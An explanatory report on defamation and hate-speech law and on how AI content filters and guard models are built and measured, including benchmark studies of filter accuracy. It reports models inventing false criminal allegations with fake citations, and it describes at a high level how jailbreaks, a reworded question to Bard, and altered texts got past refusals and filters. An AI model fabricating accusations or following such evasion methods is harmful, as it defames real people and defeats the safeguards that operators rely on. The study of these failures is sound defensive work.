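# Filtering defamatory and hateful text from AI text generators, one request at a time and in bulk

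## What are defamatory and hateful text, and where can a system stop them?

AI text generators are programs that write in reply to a request. The best known are chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. Each chatbot runs on a large language model, a statistical system trained on a huge body of text to predict which words are likely to come next. Some of what these systems write harms people, by spreading false allegations about individuals or demeaning whole groups. Developers try to prevent both through training and through filters, which are automatic checks on what goes into a model and what comes out.

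### Defamation

Defamation is a false statement of fact about an identifiable person, communicated to others, that harms the person's reputation. It is called libel when written and slander when spoken. Each American state has its own version of the rule, but they share a core. According to the Restatement (Second) of Torts, a much-cited summary of American law quoted in Open Casebook's *Defamation*, the statement must harm the person's reputation enough to "lower him in the estimation of the community" or deter others from dealing with him.

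Suppose Dora Venning, a fictional bookkeeper, keeps the accounts of a small charity. "Venning took $40,000 from the charity" is a statement of fact, because bank records could prove it true or false. "Venning is a horrible woman" is only an insult, and "Venning was the worst treasurer the charity ever had" is an opinion. Justia's *Defamation Law* points out that not every rude or offensive statement is legally defamatory. In Arizona, a claim needs a provably false statement and cannot rest on an opinion, according to *§ 6.4.4 Introduction*. The Digital Media Law Project's *Defamation* calls falsity the crux, because truth defeats the claim however much damage the statement does. If Venning had taken the money, an article saying so would not defame her, even if she lost her job over it.

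The remaining elements depend less on the wording. Readers must be able to tell which Dora Venning the statement concerns. Someone must also publish it, which here means sharing it with at least one other person. A chatbot's answer to a single stranger may be enough, but an answer that only Venning reads is not. The claimant must also show fault, and Nolo's *When Artificial Intelligence Defames You, Who's Liable?*, a legal guide for the public, explains the American standards. A private person like Venning has to show negligence, meaning carelessness. A politician or celebrity has to show "actual malice", meaning that whoever made the statement knew it was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. A language model has no state of mind, so a claimant must show that a company or a user was at fault, and Nolo expects that to be difficult in a case against a developer.

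A filter has only text to work on. It can pick out a factual claim about a named person and estimate how damaging the claim would be. It can't establish falsity, publication or fault from the text alone, because falsity depends on what happened at the charity, and publication and fault depend on what people did. Definitions written for filters partly reflect these limits. Meta's Llama Guard 4 is a guard model, a language model trained or instructed to label text as allowed or not allowed under a written policy. Its defamation category, which NVIDIA's *Llama-Guard-4-12B Overview* reproduces, covers responses that are "both verifiably false and likely to injure a living person's reputation". This definition omits fault and publication but keeps falsity, the hardest element to judge from the text alone.

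### Hateful text

Hateful text demeans or dehumanises people because of a protected characteristic such as race, religion or sexuality. It need not be false or name anyone. International human rights law has no universal definition of it, as the United Nations' *Understanding hate speech* acknowledges. The UN's working definition covers any communication that attacks a person or group, or uses pejorative or discriminatory language about them, on the basis of who they are. It excludes remarks about states, religious leaders and tenets of faith, so it covers mockery of believers but not of their doctrines.

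Criminal law is usually narrower. The European Union's *Council Framework Decision 2008/913/JHA* (2008) requires member states to punish public incitement to violence or hatred against people because of their race, colour, religion, descent, or national or ethnic origin. The list does not include sexuality, gender or disability. Member states may also choose to punish only conduct that is threatening, abusive or insulting, or that is likely to disturb public order.

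In the United States the government may not punish hateful text merely for being hateful. The Congressional Research Service's *The First Amendment* lists the narrow categories of speech that the Constitution largely leaves unprotected, which include defamation but not hate speech. The Future of Free Speech's *Hate Speech and the First Amendment* (2026) traces the rule through the Supreme Court's decisions, including one from 1992 that struck down a city's ban on burning crosses and swastikas. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Supreme Court unanimously reaffirms* reports that two opinions in *Matal v. Tam* (2017), each for four justices, agreed on this rule. Hateful text loses protection if it makes a genuine threat of violence, or if it incites people to break the law immediately and they are likely to do so.

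The First Amendment restrains the government, however, and leaves companies free to set stricter rules for their own products. In the guide to its moderation models, OpenAI classes a text as hate if it expresses or encourages hatred of people for their race, ethnicity, nationality, caste, religion, gender, sexual orientation or disability. Hatred of other groups, such as chess players in OpenAI's example, counts as harassment. Meta's list of protected characteristics for Llama Guard 4 adds gender identity and serious disease. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* bans the promotion of "hateful behavior" and, separately, of discrimination based on protected attributes.

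Because of these differences, two filters can treat the same text differently and both be working correctly. For example, a post that demeans people with a serious illness violates Meta's policy. Whether it violates OpenAI's depends on whether the illness counts as a disability. The European decision does not require anyone to punish the post, and American law protects it.

### How such text arises

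Sometimes the user asks for defamatory text. For example, a former colleague with a grudge tells a chatbot to write a Facebook post with the false claim that Venning stole from the charity.

Sometimes the model invents the defamatory claim. For example, a prospective employer who half remembers a news story about someone else might ask a chatbot, "What was the scandal about Dora Venning?" There was none, but the chatbot might reply that police charged her with embezzlement in 2019. *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley, 2023) explains that a model that has learned only to continue text plausibly will generally not decline a question, and the most plausible continuation of a question about wrongdoing is an account of some wrongdoing. The model tends to reproduce the facts about people who appear often in its training data, but relies on loose statistical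 associations for everyone else. ChatGPT 3.5 falsely stated that Lemley, a law professor, had broken the law in a field he writes about, probably because his name appears so often beside the subject. Such answers can include made-up quotations and references to nonexistent articles, which make them look like real reporting. The problem persisted after 2023. Nolo describes a false accusation against a US senator, with invented citations, that Google's Gemma model produced in the autumn of 2025.

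The model can also repeat a falsehood from a source. For example, a user pastes in a gossip site's article, which wrongly reports that a court convicted Venning, and asks for a summary. The same thing can happen when a chatbot searches the web and adds the pages it finds to its prompt, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. Developers adopted it partly to reduce fabrication, and some studies found that it does. But the answers can be no more accurate than the pages they draw on, and a model can still produce a false summary of a truthful article. Henderson and colleagues cite a test of AI search engines in which the citations fully supported only 51.5% of the generated sentences.

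Hateful text arises in the same ways as defamatory text. A user can request it, or ask for a summary or translation of a hateful article. A model can also produce it without being asked, from associations in its training data. In one experiment that Henderson and colleagues cite, an early version of GPT-3 linked the word "Muslim" with "terrorist" in nearly a quarter of the test outputs.

### One request and the points of control

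The former colleague might next ask for a post saying that Venning robbed the charity and that people of her religion are all thieves. This request combines a false allegation with hateful text. The company that runs the chatbot can intervene at five points.

Long before anyone types a request, developers may remove some unwanted material from the training data. They then train the model on answers written by people, including refusals. After that, they train it on people's ratings of its own answers, to make the kinds of answer people rate highly more likely. This last step is called *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, and Meta's report on its Llama 2 model, quoted in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024), includes defamation among the risks it was meant to reduce. OpenAI sets out the behaviour it wants in its Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model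 Spec* (2026) calls its "formal framework for model behavior". The February 2025 version included a rule against hateful content directed at protected groups, according to thezvi's summary in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*.

A model with this training can draw on the whole conversation and would probably refuse to write the remark about Venning's religion, but it has no record of what happened at the charity. Refusals are also unreliable. In 2023 Google's Bard declined to answer a plain question about accusations against Henderson, but when the question was reworded, it produced detailed, false allegations of misconduct. Training can also make a model too cautious. Henderson and colleagues warn that a developer afraid of defamation suits could tune a model to write only favourable things about everyone, which would hide real wrongdoing by public figures.

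An input filter can check a request before the model answers. The line about religion gives the filter plenty of evidence, and if the filter blocks the request, the model never writes the post. But the filter can examine only the request. The employer's question about a scandal contains no hateful word and no allegation, so the filter has no good reason to stop it, and the harm appears only in the answer. Input filters can also block requests that the model would have handled well. NVIDIA reports that in some of Meta's internal tests, input filtering with Llama Guard 4 reduced violations more than output filtering did, but also increased refusals more.

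An output filter checks what the model has written, before or while the user sees it. It has nothing to block if the model answered an ugly request decently, and it can catch hateful wording that nobody asked for. It is much less able to catch a false allegation, because "Venning took $40,000" reads the same whether or not she took it. Meta acknowledges that judging defamation fully may require up-to-date factual knowledge, and it recommends more complex systems where the risk matters. None of the thirteen categories in OpenAI's moderation models is defamation, though an allegation in abusive language might register as harassment. When an application displays an answer as the model writes it, OpenAI's scores arrive only after the answer is complete, and the user may have read most of it by then.

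If the colleague keeps trying, the company can act on the account. Anthropic may warn users, slow or limit their access, or suspend or end it. According to its *Transparency & content moderation*, OpenAI has similar powers, considers past or repeat violations, has people review some flagged content, and lets users appeal. Twenty attempts to smear the same woman are better evidence of intent than one, but an account's history covers only that account. Anthropic forbids users to coordinate abuse across several accounts or to return under a new one after a ban, but it can enforce this only when it detects them. This limit matters most for bulk operations, which automatically generate and publish large numbers of texts, often by rewriting articles from other sites. Someone running an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download and use without the developer's service or filters, has no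 account to suspend. The employer who received an invented criminal charge has broken no rule, so action on that account would be pointless.

The last point of control comes after publication. OpenAI can stop users from sharing a particular piece of content and can block certain search results from appearing in its products. People can report illegal material through OpenAI's online form, *Report Content*, which asks for the web addresses. The company first hears from somebody who knows the truth at this stage, when Venning can send a notice reporting that the system is making a particular false statement about her. By then other people may have read the statement, and if someone has posted it on Facebook, OpenAI cannot delete the post.

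### Measuring a filter

Many filters produce a score. OpenAI's moderation models give a text a number between 0 and 1 for each category, and a higher number means greater confidence that the text belongs there. The operator picks a threshold, the score above which the filter treats a text as a violation. Imagine 100 chatbot answers, of which human reviewers judge ten to be hateful, and a filter with its threshold at 0.5:

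| | Filter flags it | Filter passes it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful | 7 | 3 | 10 |
| Acceptable | 9 | 81 | 90 |
| Total | 16 | 84 | 100 |

Recall is the share of violating texts that the filter catches, here 7 out of 10, or 70%. Precision is the share of flagged texts that really are violations, 7 out of 16, or 44%. The false positive rate is the share of acceptable texts that the filter wrongly flags, 9 out of 90, or 10%. The F1 score combines precision and recall in a single number from 0 to 1:

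F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.44 × 0.70 ÷ (0.44 + 0.70) ≈ 0.54

Suppose the operator raises the threshold to 0.8 and the filter flags only seven answers, five hateful and two acceptable. Precision rises to 71% and the false positive rate drops to about 2%, but recall falls to 50%. F1 rises to 0.59 even though two more hateful answers reach users. F1 weights precision and recall equally, which may suit a service for historians, who need to discuss hateful material, better than one for children.

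Precision also depends on how rare violations are. With the threshold back at 0.5 and the same recall and false positive rate, if only 10 answers in 10,000 are hateful, the filter catches 7 of them and wrongly flags 999 of the others, so fewer than one flag in a hundred is correct. These rates are invented, but Meta's own tests of Llama Guard 4 on English text gave similar ones, with a recall of 69% and a false positive rate of 11%, averaged across thirteen kinds of harmful content. OpenAI advises developers to treat its scores as signals rather than as automatic decisions to block. It also warns that rules built on particular scores may need recalibrating because it keeps upgrading the model that produces them.

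## How does a filter decide that a text is hateful?

Dora Venning's former colleague wanted a post saying that people of her religion are all thieves. None of those words is a slur, and "thieves" appears in plenty of harmless news reports. The sentence is hateful because it accuses everyone of one religion of being a thief, and a filter has to detect that from how the words combine. Filters come in four main designs. They differ most in where the policy (the definition of what counts as hateful) is kept, and so in what an operator must do to change it.

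| Design | Input | Output | How to change the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | The text | A match or no match | Edit the list |
| Scoring classifier | The text | A number from 0 to 1 for each category | Retrain on new labelled examples |
| Guard model with fixed categories | The request, or the request and the answer | "Safe", or "unsafe" with category codes | Retrain on new labelled examples |
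| Model that reads a policy | The text and a written policy | A label, often with reasons | Edit the written policy |

### Word lists

A word-list filter flags any text that contains a banned word or phrase. It is fast and cheap to run, an operator can change the list in seconds, and anyone can see why it flagged a text. But it would let through the line about Venning's religion and flag a history lesson that quotes a slur.

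OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), prepared with the online-safety organisation ROOST, similarly says that keyword rules handle clear cases well but can struggle with satire, coded language and borderline material. It recommends keeping such rules to act quickly on obvious violations and passing only the ambiguous texts to a language model.

### Classifiers that return a score

A classifier learns from examples. People label thousands of texts as hateful or acceptable, and training adjusts the classifier until its scores agree with the labels as closely as possible. In a typical design, a neural network converts the text into a list of numbers, *h*, which reflects the words and their context. A final step multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds the results together with a constant *b*, and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1:

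score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

A total of 0 gives a score of 0.5, 2 gives 0.88, and −2 gives 0.12. Because *h* depends on context, "people of her religion are all thieves" can score high while "police caught the thieves" scores low.

A traditional classifier never receives the written policy as input. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that it has to infer the policy from what the texts labelled unsafe have in common. A developer who wants to change the policy must change the examples and train the classifier again. OpenAI did this when it added 69,000 synthetic examples to the training data of an earlier moderation model. The model's score on hateful content, which summarises precision and recall across all thresholds, rose from 0.417 to 0.551, where 1 is perfect. A customer of a moderation service can't retrain the classifier, and can only move the threshold or ignore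 a category.

OpenAI's moderation endpoint, a free online service for developers, returns a yes-or-no flag for each category as well as a score. One category covers hate, and another covers hate that also involves violence or serious harm towards the group. A developer can get scores for a user's request and the model's answer in the same call that generates the answer. OpenAI warns that even a refusal can trigger a flag if it discusses the harmful material, as a chatbot might when it explains to the colleague why the remark is bigoted.

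The other well-known scoring service, Perspective API, comes from Jigsaw, a unit of Google. One of its scores is for "identity attack", its nearest equivalent to hateful text. The service is still running in early December 2026, but Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as its last day. Jigsaw accepted new usage requests only until February and is offering no direct help with moving to another tool. It says it is closing the service because AI has advanced and there is less demand for a separate tool of this kind.

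Perspective's judgments will still affect newer filters after the service closes, because researchers have used them as training labels. *From Judgment to Interference* (Li, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) labelled a batch of machine-written answers by majority vote of Perspective, OpenAI's endpoint and Llama Guard. This is much cheaper than paying people to label them, but when two of the three services make the same mistake, the new filter learns from a wrong label.

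### Guard models with fixed categories

Llama Guard 4, which Meta released in April 2025, labels images as well as text. It has 12 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training, and runs on a single graphics processor. According to the model's documentation, *Llama Guard 4 12B*, Meta made it by cutting down a larger model, Llama 4 Scout, and training what remained on labelled examples. The operator gives the model a user's request, or a request together with the answer. The model generates the word "safe", or "unsafe" followed by the codes of the categories violated. For the colleague's post, a good result would be "unsafe" with S5, the code for defamation, and S10, the code for hate.

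Thirteen of the fourteen categories are based on a taxonomy from MLCommons, an industry consortium, and Meta added one for the abuse of tools that run code. S10 covers responses that "demean or dehumanize people on the basis of their sensitive, personal characteristics", and its definition lists eleven characteristics, including religious affiliation. But hate-motivated crimes are in other categories. A text that encourages violence against worshippers belongs under S1, violent crimes, and one that encourages people to threaten them belongs under S2, non-violent crimes. An operator who acted only on S10 might let through some of the most dangerous hateful text.

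Llama Guard 4 can check the request, the answer, or both. Checking the request can make it unnecessary to generate an answer. Meta says that checking both gives additional security, but it also gives the system two chances to block acceptable text.

Meta's published accuracy figures are for output filtering:

| Text | Recall | False positive rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 69% | 11% | 0.61 |
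| Average of seven other languages | 43% | 3% | 0.51 |

The seven languages are French, German, Hindi, Italian, Portuguese, Spanish and Thai. In these languages the model blocks fewer acceptable answers than in English but misses more violations, 57 in every 100 compared with 31. The previous version, Llama Guard 3, caught a slightly larger share of violations in the seven languages and a slightly smaller share in English.

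Hate has no more weight in the averages than sexual content or election misinformation, so recall on hateful text could be well above or below 69%. Meta also used its own test set. It left out competing filters because they follow different policies, which would make a direct comparison misleading.

OpenAI's guide calls models of this kind "prebaked" because their definitions are fixed in training. An operator can ignore S10 flags, but cannot easily extend S10 to a group that Meta left out, such as homeless people. Llama Guard 4 is open-weight, so the operator can retrain it, but that takes labelled examples and computing power.

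### Models that read a policy

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in October 2025, judges a text against a written policy that the operator supplies along with it. The open-weight model, which comes in two sizes of about 120 billion and 20 billion parameters, works through the policy step by step before it gives a label. If the operator changes a sentence of the policy, the model applies the new wording to the next text.

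OpenAI's guide recommends a policy in four parts: instructions, definitions of key terms, criteria for what does and does not violate the policy, and four to six short borderline examples. A charity that runs an online forum might write that a post violates the policy if it accuses all followers of a religion of crime or immorality. Its examples might include "People of that religion are all thieves" as a violation and "My uncle thinks people of that religion are all thieves, and he's wrong" as acceptable. The operator also specifies whether the answer should be a bare 0 or 1, a category code, or a code with a short rationale.

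A policy's wording matters much as it would for human moderators. The guide advises against words such as "generally" and "usually", and suggests sending ambiguous cases to a person. Early testing suggested that policies work best at 400 to 600 tokens (the words and word fragments that language models process). The model can give reasonable results with policies of around 10,000 tokens, but too much detail may confuse it. Adding more policies to the same prompt also causes a small but meaningful loss of accuracy. Operators can build on existing policies, since a policy for this kind of model is a document that people can share. In March 2026 OpenAI published a ready-made set for protecting teenagers in *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens*.

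OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports a test in which the two models judged each text under several policies at once. A model's answer counted as correct only if every label matched the reference labels. The larger model got 46.3% of texts right, the smaller 43.6%, and GPT-5 Thinking, a much bigger general-purpose model, 43.2%. On a set of texts that OpenAI published in 2022 for testing moderation, both safeguard models had an F1 score of 0.83.

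The flexibility of gpt-oss-safeguard comes with drawbacks. OpenAI found that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of well-labelled examples can still outperform it, so an operator with a stable policy and plenty of data may do better with the older design. The reasoning also takes time and computing power. In some of its recent launches, OpenAI used as much as 16% of total computing power for safety reasoning with a related internal model. The reasoning is also an imperfect guide to how the model reached its label, because it can include invented content that doesn't reflect the policy.

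If a policy is long, the filter also has to find the relevant part. *Classification is a RAG problem* (Willats, Pennington and colleagues, 2025) does this with retrieval-augmented generation, the technique that chatbots use to add web pages to their prompts. Its Contextual Policy Engine splits a hate policy into passages and searches for those relevant to the text. A language model then judges the text against these passages and returns a label, the type of hate, the group attacked and an explanation.

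The first test compared the engine with three existing filters, restricted to their hate categories. It used HateCheck, a public set of 3,728 short test sentences, about two-thirds of them hateful. The engine had an F1 of 0.988, compared with 0.996 for OpenAI's endpoint, 0.887 for Llama Guard 3 and 0.851 for Perspective with a threshold of 0.5. On standard hate speech, the engine was therefore about as good as the best of the three filters, but no better.

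Its advantage appeared when the policy changed. The researchers wrote 1,380 new sentences about Trump voters, homeless people and furries (people who identify with animal characters), and added those groups to the engine's policy. The engine's F1 dropped only to 0.972, while OpenAI's was 0.923, Llama Guard 3's was 0.420 and Perspective's was 0.143. This tests adaptability, not accuracy, because the other filters didn't have the new policy. A filter whose policy doesn't protect Trump voters is working correctly when it lets an insult to them through.

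The researchers then removed one group at a time from the policy. The engine allowed between 97% and 99% of the sentences about the removed group, as it should have. But while it caught 94% of hateful sentences about Trump voters under the full policy, it caught 86% after the researchers removed furries from the policy and 85% after they removed homeless people. Willats and colleagues suspect that overlapping definitions in the policy caused the drop. Whatever the cause, an operator who edits one line needs to test the rest of the policy again. The researchers work for Contextual AI, which makes the engine, and HateCheck's sentences are much tidier than most of what people write.

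### Checking the whole answer or each token

Chatbots usually display an answer one token at a time, while they are still generating it. An output filter can check the answer once it is finished or while it is being generated. *SalamahBench* (Abdelnasser, Alharbi and colleagues, 2026) calls these whole-response and token-level classification. A token-level filter classifies the text again after every token, based on everything up to that point.

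With a whole-response filter, the operator can hold the answer back until the check is complete, or show it immediately and withdraw it if the filter flags it. Showing it immediately adds no delay, but users may read the hateful part before it disappears. Holding it back can mean a long wait. Timings in *Predict, Don't React* (Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues, 2026) imply that one model with 8 billion parameters took about 10 milliseconds to generate a token, and one with 70 billion took about 100. At those speeds, a 300-token answer takes 3 seconds on the smaller model and 30 on the larger, and the user would see nothing until the answer had been generated and checked.

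The token-level filters that Kavumba and colleagues timed took between 2.4 and 9.5 milliseconds per decision. That was less than either model needed to generate the next token, so the check can run between tokens and the user barely notices it. A model that reasons through a written policy is too slow for this. OpenAI sometimes runs its internal version of such a model in the background while the user reads, and intervenes if the model detects a violation.

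An ordinary filter works badly on unfinished text because it is trained on complete answers. Li and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion parameters this way. It wrongly flagged about 7% of harmless answers when run on the complete text, but wrongly stopped 37% when run after every token.

The Streaming Content Monitor learns from labels on individual words. A language model first marked the harmful sentences in about 29,000 answers, and its developers then labelled every noun, verb and adjective in those sentences as harmful. These labels are crude, since a harmless noun in a hateful sentence gets the same label as the insult beside it. Even so, the 7-billion-parameter version caught 97% of harmful answers and wrongly stopped only about 2% of harmless ones. On average, it stopped an answer after reading 18% of it.

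StreamGuard, the filter that Kavumba and colleagues built, tries to predict where an answer is heading. To create its training data, they cut answers off at various points and had four language models each write four continuations. Another filter scored the sixteen results for harm, and the average became the score that StreamGuard should give the unfinished text:

target = (score₁ + score₂ + … + score₁₆) ÷ 16

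Suppose the answer to the colleague has reached "People of her religion are", which is not yet hateful. If twelve of the sixteen continuations demeaned believers and scored 1, and the other four scored 0, the target would be 0.75, and StreamGuard could stop the answer before the insult. If the same words appeared in a reply to a question about religious holidays, most continuations would be harmless and the target would be close to 0.

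On 813 unsafe answers, the 8-billion-parameter version of StreamGuard intervened on time in 92.6% of cases, late in 2.5% and never in 4.9%. Qwen3Guard-Stream, an earlier token-level filter of the same size, missed 7.9%. "On time" means by the end of the first unsafe sentence, so a user might read nearly all of a hateful remark before the answer stopped.

Filters that check an answer while it is being generated are slightly less accurate than those that wait for the whole answer. Across six public test sets, StreamGuard's average F1 was 0.819, against 0.836 for the best filter that waited. The Streaming Content Monitor scored much higher, at about 0.97, but Li and colleagues tested it on answers from the same collection they had trained it on. The public sets are probably a better guide to how a token-level filter would perform on unfamiliar text. All of these results cover harmful content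 in general, of which hateful text is only one part.

### Rare violations and the choice of threshold

Meta's English figures for Llama Guard 4 look respectable until the filter meets ordinary traffic, in which violations are rare. Suppose a chatbot produces 10,000 answers, of which 100 are violations:

| | Filter flags it | Filter passes it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violation | 69 | 31 | 100 |
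| Acceptable | 1,089 | 8,811 | 9,900 |
| Total | 1,158 | 8,842 | 10,000 |

The filter catches 69 violations and misses 31. It also wrongly flags 1,089 of the 9,900 acceptable answers (11%), so only 69 of its 1,158 flags are correct (about 6%). An operator who blocked every flagged answer would block almost sixteen acceptable answers for each violation.

Meta's F1 of 0.61 implies that roughly half of the flags in its tests were correct, so violations must have been far more common in the test set than one in a hundred. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* reports that about 7% of ToxicChat, a collection of real requests to a public chatbot, is toxic. If 7% of the 10,000 answers were violations, about 32% of the same filter's flags would be correct.

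An operator who can't change how common violations are can still change how much evidence the filter needs. The Streaming Content Monitor has a setting for this, the number of harmful tokens that it must find before it stops an answer. When Li and colleagues raised that number, precision rose from about 0.84 to 0.98 and recall fell from about 0.99 to 0.91. Harmful answers made up 44% of their data, so these figures correspond to false positive rates of about 15% and 1.5%. Applied to the chatbot with 100 violations in 10,000 answers, they give:

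| Setting | Violations caught | Violations missed | Acceptable answers stopped | Share of stops that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few harmful tokens needed | 99 | 1 | about 1,500 | about 6% |
| More harmful tokens needed | 91 | 9 | about 150 | nearly 40% |

The stricter standard of evidence lets eight more violations through but stops about 1,350 fewer acceptable answers. Moving the threshold on a score has a similar effect. Li and colleagues suggest the sensitive setting for children's services and a more tolerant one for customer support, where users would resent having ordinary answers cut off.

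A second filter can ease the trade-off. For biology and self-harm, OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers with high recall to pick out relevant texts, which its slower reasoning model then reviews. If an operator did the same for hateful text with Llama Guard 4 as the first filter, the reasoning model would review 1,158 answers instead of 10,000 and could clear many of the 1,089 wrong flags. But it would never receive the 31 violations that the first filter missed. The first filter therefore needs a low threshold, even though most of what it flags will be acceptable.

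## How reliably do filters catch hateful text, and what do they block by mistake?

Meta's figures for Llama Guard 4 cover harmful content in general, but two studies have measured how well filters catch hateful text specifically. The researchers had language models write about particular groups of people, sorted the texts into hateful and harmless, and ran filters on them.

### HateBench and its replication

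Shen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *HateBench*, sent six language models short requests about 34 groups defined by race, religion, citizenship, gender, sexual orientation or disability. Half of the requests asked for something good or neutral about the group, and half for something toxic, harmful or negative. The researchers sent every request on its own and also inside two "jailbreaks", texts written to make a model ignore its safety training. Three of the researchers labelled the 11,016 answers by hand, using the United Nations' definition of hate speech. Without the refusals, this left 3,641 hateful texts and 4,197 harmless ones. Only 340 of the hateful texts came from plain requests, and the rest came from jailbreaks.

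The team then ran eight filters on the texts. These are the results for three of them:

| Filter | F1 | Recall | Precision | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TweetHate | 0.864 | 81% | 89% | 8% |
| OpenAI's moderation endpoint (older model) | 0.852 | 90% | 81% | 19% |
| Perspective API | 0.821 | 87% | 77% | 22% |

TweetHate, a free classifier trained on Twitter posts, missed about one hateful text in five and wrongly flagged about one harmless text in twelve. OpenAI's filter missed only one hateful text in ten but wrongly flagged nearly one harmless text in five. The paper does not report these false positive rates, but they can be calculated from its other figures. Hateful text is far rarer in ordinary traffic than in this test, so most flags from either filter, or from Llama Guard 4, would be wrong there.

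Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026), in *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs*, checked whether the results still held by rerunning the filters on the original hand-labelled texts and adding omni-moderation, OpenAI's newer model. TweetHate again came first, with an F1 of 0.844, and OpenAI's two models tied at 0.838. Most of TweetHate's apparent drop from 0.864 comes from a difference in how F1 was calculated. Shen and colleagues averaged the F1 scores for hateful and harmless text, while the replication used only the score for hateful text. Calculated the second way, the original precision and recall give an F1 of 0.848.

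Omni-moderation had an overall F1 of about 0.84, but its score varied widely depending on which model wrote the text. It scored 0.94 on text from GPT-3.5 and 0.66 on text from GPT-4.

Part of that fall occurs because hateful texts were rarer in the GPT-4 set, which lowers precision. Of the texts the researchers kept, 72% of those from GPT-3.5 were hateful, compared with 31% of those from GPT-4. A filter that caught 95% of hateful texts and wrongly flagged 19% of harmless ones would score 0.94 on the GPT-3.5 texts and about 0.80 on the GPT-4 texts. This difference does not explain the rest of the fall, from 0.80 to 0.66.

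Perspective wrongly flagged about 19% of GPT-3.5's harmless texts and 54% of GPT-4's. Shen and colleagues found that swearing was a likely reason for the difference. GPT-4 often swore for emphasis, even in compliments, and 53% of its harmless texts contained profanity, compared with 17% of GPT-3.5's. GPT-4's wording was also more varied and harder to read, which may have made its texts even harder to classify. TweetHate was affected much less, with its F1 score falling only from 0.840 on GPT-3.5's texts to 0.824 on GPT-4's.

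Both papers conclude that filters need updating as language models change. The advice is sensible, but the evidence for it is mostly this one comparison between two models that are now years old. The comparison also shows more clearly that filters handle profanity poorly than that they handle advanced models poorly.

The filters did worse on text written by people than on text written by machines. On posts from Reddit, Twitter and YouTube, Shen and colleagues measured an F1 of 0.742 for TweetHate and 0.632 for OpenAI's older model. TweetHate's result is surprising because it was trained on human posts. Human text may be harder to classify because people are often less direct, while a text generator told to write something toxic about a group tends to be blunt and name the group.

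### Which models still write hateful text

Becker and colleagues also generated a new set of texts. They used the original six language models and added three: GPT-5-nano, the smaller version of OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS, and a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters. The requests and jailbreaks were the same as before. The nine models produced 16,524 samples, of which 5,054 were hateful, 5,899 harmless and 5,571 refusals. Each model answered 1,836 times:

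| Model | Hateful | Harmless | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 455 | 338 | 1,043 |
| GPT-4 | 0 | 699 | 1,137 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0 | 315 | 1,521 |
| GPT-OSS | 0 | 316 | 1,520 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 1,253 | 577 | 6 |

The other four, all older open-weight models, produced between 742 and 874 hateful samples each.

In the original study, GPT-4 wrote 321 hateful texts and GPT-3.5 wrote 1,079. Becker and colleagues think that OpenAI has since blocked both jailbreaks for GPT-4 and one of the two for GPT-3.5. The zeros therefore show that two old, published jailbreaks no longer work on these models, but a newer jailbreak might produce a different result.

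The Mistral model refused only six of 1,836 requests and gave 1,253 hateful answers. Only 918 of the requests asked for something negative, so at least 335 of the hateful answers came in reply to requests for something good or neutral, presumably with a jailbreak attached. GPT-OSS is also open-weight but wrote nothing hateful in this test, so downloadable models don't necessarily comply with such requests. The difference lies in how the developers trained the two models.

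These counts may matter more to an operator than the filters' scores. If a model refuses nearly every hateful request, its output filter has little left to catch, and most of what it flags will be harmless. An operator using the Mistral model would rely almost entirely on the filter to block hateful text.

Both teams also altered hateful texts to get them past the filters. This often worked, though somewhat less often against OpenAI's newer model than against its predecessor.

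### What these scores leave out

Becker and colleagues had 16,000 samples, too many to label by hand, so they used another language model, GPT-5-mini, to label them. They checked 900 of its labels and agreed with 87.6%. On the original hand-labelled texts, GPT-5-mini matched the human labels 86.4% of the time, and its F1 for hateful text was 0.865. That is barely better than the best filters, so GPT-5-mini made errors about as often as the filters it was used to grade.

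In most of its disagreements with the human labels on the original texts (748 of 1,066), the judge also erred by calling a harmless text hateful. The hand-labelled scores are the safer guide, because a filter that is oversensitive in the same way has its mistakes marked as correct on the new texts. On those texts, omni-moderation scored 0.89 and TweetHate 0.82, though the two had scored almost the same on the hand-labelled ones. Becker and colleagues suspect that omni-moderation gained because OpenAI also made the judge.

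The replication's F1 scores are favorable to every filter because the researchers tried many thresholds on the test texts and reported each filter's highest F1. An operator has to choose a threshold before the traffic arrives. This makes little difference for TweetHate, whose F1 stayed nearly level across a wide range of thresholds. It matters more for omni-moderation and Perspective, whose F1 dropped at thresholds above and below the best one, so their figures are best read as the most an operator could expect on similar text.

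The text was also rather simple. The researchers capped answers at 256 tokens, and the typical one in the new set was 63 words long. Every request named a group outright. The filters were tested on text close to remarks such as "people of her religion are all thieves." Neither study shows how well they would handle a long article that never insults anyone but mentions a suspect's religion only when the suspect belongs to one particular faith.

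### Harmless text about gay and transgender people

In the replication, Perspective correctly flagged 87 hateful samples about gay people but wrongly flagged 508 harmless ones, so only about 15% of its flags for this group were right. Eight of the nine filters had trouble with text about gay people. One of the harmless texts they flagged described gay people as awesome and had a narrator who was glad to be gay.

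Shen and colleagues had already found part of the reason by removing one word at a time from 1,000 texts and measuring how far each filter's score moved. "Gay" had more influence than any other word on the scores from Perspective, OpenAI's older model and TweetHate. "Lesbian", "whites" and "Asians" also ranked high for all three, among words such as "weak" and "confused". Becker and colleagues suggest that people on many online forums have long used "gay" as an insult. If so, a classifier trained on such posts would learn to treat the word itself as a warning sign.

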